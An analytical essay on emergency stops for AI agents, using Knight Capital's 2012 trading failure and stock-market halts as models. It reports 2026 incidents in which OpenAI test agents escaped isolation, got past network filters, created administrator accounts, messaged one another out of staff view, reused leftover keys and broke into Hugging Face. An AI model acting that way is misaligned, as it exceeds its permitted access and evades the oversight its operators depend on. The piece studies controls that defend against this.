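Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated what went wrong. According to its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code once counted the shares it had bought or sold for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the old code again.

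In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old code. On 1 August, orders with this switch ran correctly on the seven updated servers but started the old code on the eighth. Without its counter, the old code kept sending orders for shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. An AI agent makes the same mistake when it pays again because a payment confirmation was lost.

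The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at a rate of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

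Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 emails that named the router and the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and the recipients generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the software couldn't match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the router. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

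The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code, which they suspected was the cause, from the seven servers where it worked. The old code began running on those servers too. Knight had no written instructions for such an incident, and the router kept trading while people looked for the cause.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on them.

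### The missing check

The SEC's order points to a simple control that the router lacked, which is comparing the orders leaving it with the orders that had entered. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, it should refuse to buy any more. This check would have caught the fault at the first surplus order, without an estimate of normal trading speed. The router legitimately handled at least 1% of all trading in US shares, so a velocity threshold would have had to allow for that much trading and would have reacted later.

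A dollar limit would also have worked. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have tripped in about a second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after 41 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $7 million.

Other kinds of limits would have done little. Knight capped the price of customers' orders, but the cap didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. A refusal counter like Kova's probably wouldn't have tripped either, because the exchanges were carrying out the trades.

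Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for the same weakness elsewhere. The SEC criticised Knight's habit of preventing only exact repeats of past problems.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or that give customers such access. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must refuse two kinds of orders before they reach the market:

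- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, alone or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates.

The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Like a rate limit, these controls leave the broker running, so it can still send smaller orders or orders that reduce its risk. Knight had a true circuit breaker in another part of the company, which automatically shut down certain trading strategies once they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

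The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explain that only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. Even a sister company that trades through the broker can't control the limits. The software can come from an outside supplier that is independent of the customer. As with an agent's breaker, the party under the limits shouldn't be able to change them. The exception is a broker that trades for itself, which sets its own limits.

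The rule gives no dollar amounts. A broker has to be ready to explain why it chose a threshold, how the threshold limits losses, and how it checks that the threshold is still appropriate. Most companies that sell circuit breakers for agents don't publish that much about their default settings.

Knight's failure came more than a year after most of the rule took effect, so the rule alone didn't prevent it. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. *Market Access*, from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists problems found in later inspections of other firms. Some had unsuitable thresholds or weren't sure what their thresholds were, and some relied on a supplier's controls without understanding them. FINRA also tells firms to make sure temporary changes to a limit expire. An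 operator who gives a purchasing agent an allowance for one large batch needs the same safeguard, or the agent could spend that allowance in a runaway loop the next day.

### One firm, one stock or the whole market

Exchange halts affect everyone who wants to trade, including people who have done nothing unusual, while a broker's limits affect only that broker and its customers. The table gives the current US thresholds, mostly from *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the SEC's website for investors.

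| Control | What it measures | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's limits | one broker's or customer's orders | chosen by the broker | refuses the order |
| Single-stock halt | a stock's price against its average over the last five minutes | 5% up or down for large stocks, 10% for most others | pauses trading for 5 minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt, Level 1 | fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous day's close | 7% | stops trading for 15 minutes |
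| Market-wide halt, Level 2 | same | 13% | stops trading for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, Level 3 | same | 20% | ends trading for the day |

The first two levels of the market-wide circuit breakers don't stop trading after 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4. *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reports that on 9 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped less than five minutes after the market opened.

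The table's single-stock percentages apply to shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider limits, and the limits double for many stocks in the last 25 minutes of the day. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large stock with an average price of $25. Nobody can trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy at that price or withdraw the offer. Otherwise, trading stops for five minutes.

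Stocks reached a limit 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed, about one for every nine times. If trading had paused immediately instead of after 15 seconds, there could have been up to nine times as many pauses. A spending breaker could also refuse an agent's excess payments for 15 seconds before freezing it, but this would help only if the burst was likely to end by itself.

The committee, which consists mainly of the exchanges, concluded that the limits need no adjustment. It didn't estimate how many of the 10,763 pauses were unnecessary.

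After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points and quickly recovered, the exchanges began to halt any stock that moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), this rule halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of a single mistaken trade. The current system began replacing it in 2013. It blocks trades outside its price limits, so a mistaken trade at an extreme price can't trigger a halt.

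### 1,278 halts in one day

The new system had its first serious test on Monday, 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening after a bad day in Asian markets. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, examines what followed. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold many stocks but trade like a single one. Those 1,058 halts occurred in 327 products, an average of about three each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

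SPY, a large fund that holds the stocks in the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, but five minutes later it was back above its opening price. The trouble lasted much longer for some other funds. For almost an hour, RSP traded only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds between halts, as an analyst explains in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs*. The cause of the halt was still there each time trading resumed, as it is when a runaway agent restarts after an automatic reset.

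The halts also hindered the recovery. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. The system compares each price with the average of the last five minutes, so after a crash a return to normal looks like another extreme move. If a fund drops from $50 to $40 and the average follows it down, a return to $50 is a 25% rise, five times the usual limit for a large fund.

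It is harder to establish whether halts caused the falls in the first place. One explanation is that many stocks opened late on the New York Stock Exchange, which opens some by hand on volatile days, but this can't be the whole explanation. By 9:35, the exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to a summary of the SEC note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which is harder when many of the stocks haven't opened. But a fund that holds no stocks from that exchange fell just as far below the value of its holdings.

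*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) looked for other causes in data on 926 funds. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to be halted as those with the smallest. Funds that had lost the most waiting buy and sell orders were five times as likely to be halted as those that had lost the fewest. This suggests that heavy selling with few buyers caused much of the trouble. The evidence that the halts did harm is therefore stronger for the recovery than for the crash.

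Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker didn't trip. It depends on the official S&P 500 index, which still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that hadn't yet opened on the New York exchange. The index was down 5.2%, but at live prices the same stocks were down about 8%, past the breaker's 7% threshold. The error may have been lucky, because a 15-minute halt would have stopped trading just before prices recovered. But a breaker that works from old data will usually react too late, like the AI Studio spending cap that lagged by four days.

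### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within days, after it had halted trading on 4 and 7 January. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied both days and concludes that the breaker increased volatility and speculation and made prices slower to reflect what investors knew. Two days of halts during a crash are little evidence, though, because some of the volatility would have occurred without a breaker.

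One possible reason for the failure is the magnet effect, in which the threshold attracts the price. Suppose the index is down 6% and trading will stop when it is down 7%. An investor who may need cash this afternoon can sell now or risk being unable to sell in time. Selling now is safer, but if many investors reason this way, their sales push the index down the remaining 1% and cause the halt they feared.

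*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how circuit breakers affect a stock market. According to MIT Sloan, where Chen works, the model compares the same market with and without a breaker, so any difference must come from the breaker. In the model, prices are generally lower with a breaker. As they approach the threshold for a halt, trading increases and prices swing much more widely, which makes a halt more likely.

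A simpler calculation illustrates why wider swings matter. If a price moves at random with no trend, the chance that it will reach a threshold within a given time is

2 · (1 − Φ(d / s)),

where *d* is the distance to the threshold, *s* the standard deviation of the price's movement over that time, and Φ(x) the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. Suppose the index is one percentage point above the threshold. If *s* is half a point, the chance of a halt is about 5%. If nervous selling doubles *s* to a full point, the chance rises to 32%.

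According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt in the model can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade. A halt prevents useful trades if investors trade mainly to share risks with each other, but it can help if they are speculating irrationally.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a crash in which a few stocks were rising towards their own price limits. For these few stocks, the pull of those limits grew sixfold as the index came within three percentage points of a market-wide halt, but only on one of the study's measures.

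Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found a different pattern. In most of them, trading volume fell and the market became steadier during the phase the researchers consider crucial, when a magnet effect should bring more trading and wider swings. Both kinds of study are limited because nobody can rerun a crash without the breaker, and a market that is falling quickly will have nervous sellers anyway.

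### How far the comparison with agents goes

Knight's router behaved much like a runaway agent. It repeated an action that had already succeeded, and each order looked acceptable by itself. People were too slow to stop it, and their first repair made the problem worse, which is a good reason to freeze an agent before trying to fix it.

Runaway agents differ from Knight Capital mainly in how much of the money can be recovered. Knight could sell its unwanted shares, so it lost only about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions. An agent that spends $1,000 on model calls in a loop usually gets none of it back, so for the same spending, its owner has more reason to stop it early than Knight had. An agent that orders spare parts falls in between, because a shop may take some of them back.

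A market-wide halt is a poor model for a spending breaker. It affects many investors, who can see it coming and gain by trading before it starts. An agent with its own breaker usually has no such reason to hurry. An automatic restart also makes more sense for a market than for an agent in a loop, because investors can use the 15-minute pause to read the news and reconsider their orders.

A magnet effect could still occur when several agents share a wallet. Suppose ten agents share a breaker that trips when their spending reaches $10 within a minute, and they have already spent $7. Each has a $1 payment to make before a deadline and can see how close the breaker is to tripping. If they all rush to pay before being locked out, the third payment trips the breaker and the other seven agents miss their deadlines. If they had waited for the earlier spending to drop out of the one-minute window,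 all ten could have paid within a few minutes. None of the studies of halts tested software agents, so it is unknown whether agents would behave this way. An operator could avoid the problem by giving each agent its own counter, or by queueing payments so that rushing gives no advantage.

In August 2015, funds became hard to price when the stocks they held weren't trading. This suggests another risk for agents that depend on each other. Suppose one agent orders parts and another cancels duplicate orders. If a breaker freezes only the second agent, perhaps because a burst of cancellations looked suspicious, the first can go on buying duplicates without the agent that was limiting the loss.

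## Emergency stops for AI agents beyond spending

An AI agent can do damage that never appears on a bill, such as breaking into another company's computers. The argument for stopping it automatically is the same as for a runaway purchase:

damage before the stop ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

Agent Guardrails, the wallet monitor, is designed to complete all three steps in about three seconds. People often take longest to decide, as at Knight Capital, where the router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. Automation shortens this step most, because software can compare a count with a threshold in a fraction of a second. The formula is approximate, because the rate of harm changes and one action can do more damage than the previous thousand.

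### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the agents could attack computers, so OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents escaped this isolation while looking for material to help them solve the tests. The date comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

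| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents probing the internal network. On-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down. |
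| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to a new investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and stops the tests. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same model family. |

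OpenAI detected the problem 11 days after 8 July and took about another day to decide. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so OpenAI spent much of the delay deciding what the evidence meant. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

An automatic stop on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to probe for weaknesses, so stopping every test after such an alert could cause many false trips. After a stop, OpenAI might also have restarted the test too soon. In early July it repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing within two days, and agents were on the internet a day later. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet know how much the agents' messages to each other mattered.

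The attack was also slower than many spending loops. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. A breaker set to trip at ten actions a minute would have missed it unless the actions came in bursts.

### Control Room

OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its agents on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks research jobs and can cut off their access to models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) goes through the steps:

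1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run. The job registers with Control Room under an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough, and receives an ID.
2. The job sends this ID with every request for output from a model.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job may continue. It produces output only if the answer is yes.
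4. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped, and the engines refuse the job's next requests.

Output ends within 35 seconds of the stop order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a cache that helps the system handle many requests. Presumably the engines briefly reuse a recent permission instead of requesting a new one. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

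The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to detect a problem and decide to act. In September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the run.

OpenAI also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a flagged activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This rule would have called for a pause in June, when the test was left running because of doubt. In severe cases, the monitor can trigger the stop without waiting for a person.

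The table compares these methods with the September incident, assuming the two and a half hours began with the alert. The last column shows how much an agent could do in that time at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack.

| | Detect | Decide | Stop | Total | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September incident | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours, including the stop | – | 2 hours 45 minutes | about 450 |
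| 30-minute rule with Control Room | 15 minutes | up to 30 minutes | up to 35 seconds | about 46 minutes | about 120 |
| Automatic order with Control Room | 15 minutes | seconds | up to 35 seconds | about 16 minutes | about 40 |

Automating the decision removes most of the delay. Detection accounts for about 96% of the remaining delay, so a faster monitor would help far more than eliminating the other 35 seconds.

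An automatic stop order also removes the person who might have recognised a false alarm. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many jobs it has stopped because of false alerts. OpenAI also hasn't published independent test results, so the 35-second figure is the company's own.

Control Room fails closed, so the engines reject every research request if it breaks down. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it. Halting all research is easier to accept than halting a product with customers, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid model service don't depend on Control Room. The company has other ways to shut down public models.

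### What a stop leaves behind

Control Room doesn't end a job's own program, which can keep running without new output from the model. If an agent has already started a script that copies files, the script may still finish. Control Room also stops only one job at a time. In July, agents in separate tests shared passwords and other findings, so if one had been stopped, the others could have kept using what it had found.

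During the July cleanup, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents wouldn't have removed those keys or undone the download of four private code collections from Hugging Face.

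AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends withdrawing an agent's permissions by attaching a deny-all rule to its account. AWS warns against just stopping the agent's program, because someone could restart it with the same identity and permissions. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends issuing credentials that expire automatically.

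| What the stop cuts off | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| output from the model | Control Room | programs already running, and anyone's use of copied passwords |
| permissions | AWS's rule that denies everything | model calls through another provider, and actions under other accounts |
| credentials, after a set time | Sherlock's expiring credentials | everything until they expire |

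An operator can cut off the model to prevent new decisions and also withdraw permissions, which can stop a program that is still carrying out an earlier one.

AWS advises first saving a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and unfinished operations, then withdrawing its permissions, then notifying the systems that depend on it. This order preserves evidence, but the agent can keep acting during the copying. If copying takes a minute, an agent that makes ten $5 payments a second spends another $3,000. Blocking payments first would be better for a spending agent. Blocking them doesn't erase the agent's memory, and the payment records exist anyway.

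### Who may restart the agent

AWS recommends that software freeze an agent within minutes, but that more than one person approve restarting it. Requiring multiple approvals makes a hasty restart less likely, but it also keeps the agent frozen longer after a false alarm. AWS also recommends testing the whole procedure every three months.

In some long-running OpenAI sessions, a single user decides whether a paused agent resumes. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a monitor reviews the agent's work as a whole and can pause it. The user then examines the session and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This corrects false alarms quickly, but it relies on the user to notice a real problem. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most testers missed a dangerous command among routine requests.

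A restart is safer if something has changed since the stop. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The same fault in the network filter should do less harm if it recurs.

### A law, and the objections to stopping

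US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Both were still proposals when IT Brew described them in the autumn.

OpenAI was able to stop the test on 27 June, when its staff considered ending it and advised against doing so. A law that requires only a working switch would not have changed that decision. OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses such decisions more directly.

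Critics also worry that a shutdown could disrupt important services that rely on a model. AWS recommends preparing a fallback for each system that depends on an agent, so that a hospital's booking agent, for example, could hand over to staff. Stopping one job instead of the whole model also reduces the disruption. But a fallback costs money to maintain, and some work has no good substitute. In those cases, tripping the breaker by mistake could do more harm than many of the faults it is meant to catch.

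It may also be unclear who has the authority to stop an agent. If the agent is part of a company's software, IT Brew asks whether the software's vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide. A contract could settle that in advance, but it wouldn't help an outsider under attack. Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but couldn't switch them off. OpenAI could have done so, but it didn't know they were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the companies made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

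A capable agent might also disable the switch. This is plausible because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to parts of its research systems. Control Room partly addresses the risk by refusing all requests during a breakdown, and OpenAI continuously searches for engines running without the check. Neither measure helps once a model runs on computers outside the developer's control. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally and recommends that companies control their own agents and keep others out.

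Automatic stops have the hardest time catching harm when there is nothing to count. An agent can leak a secret in one ordinary-looking message, without a burst of actions or a refusal. AWS recommends choosing what to measure for each kind of agent, such as outgoing emails for a customer-support agent, but one email wouldn't stand out. A monitor that reads the message has a better chance of catching the leak, though it can misjudge the content.

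The July attack left countable signs, including the network probing in June. An earlier sign came on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It kept looking for a way to reach them and tried to get around the block. If it made several failed attempts, a breaker that counted refusals might have frozen it, and a person could then have seen that the task was impossible. Sherlock's list of warning signs for agents in general includes the two signals a spending breaker uses, sudden spikes in calls and repeated denials of permission.

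### Why spending is easier to guard

Payments have a common unit, so a breaker can add them up and compare the total with what the owner can afford to lose. The 17,600 actions against Hugging Face can't be added up this way. Copying one password may matter more than listing a thousand files, so a monitor has to interpret each action, which takes much more computing. Fairvisor can check a request in about a tenth of a millisecond, while OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored.

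Payments also leave a ledger kept by someone other than the agent, such as a bank or a model provider. After a circuit breaker trips, the owner can usually read the loss from that ledger, though its entries may arrive late. By contrast, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to reconstruct what the agents had done from many separate traces.

A payment normally passes through a wallet, gateway or card issuer that can refuse it. Other actions have many possible routes, and OpenAI's agents found a new one after staff had closed the old one. An agent needs output from the model for every new decision, so Control Room creates a single point of refusal by checking requests for that output. The engine can use the job ID to decline a request, much as a card issuer uses an account number to decline a payment. But Control Room has no threshold of its own, so a person or a monitor still has to detect the harm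 and order the stop.

Even for spending, the owner's circuit breaker covers only payments that pass through it. If an agent found and used someone else's card number, its own wallet would not record the payment, and only the shop, the card network or the card's issuer could refuse it.
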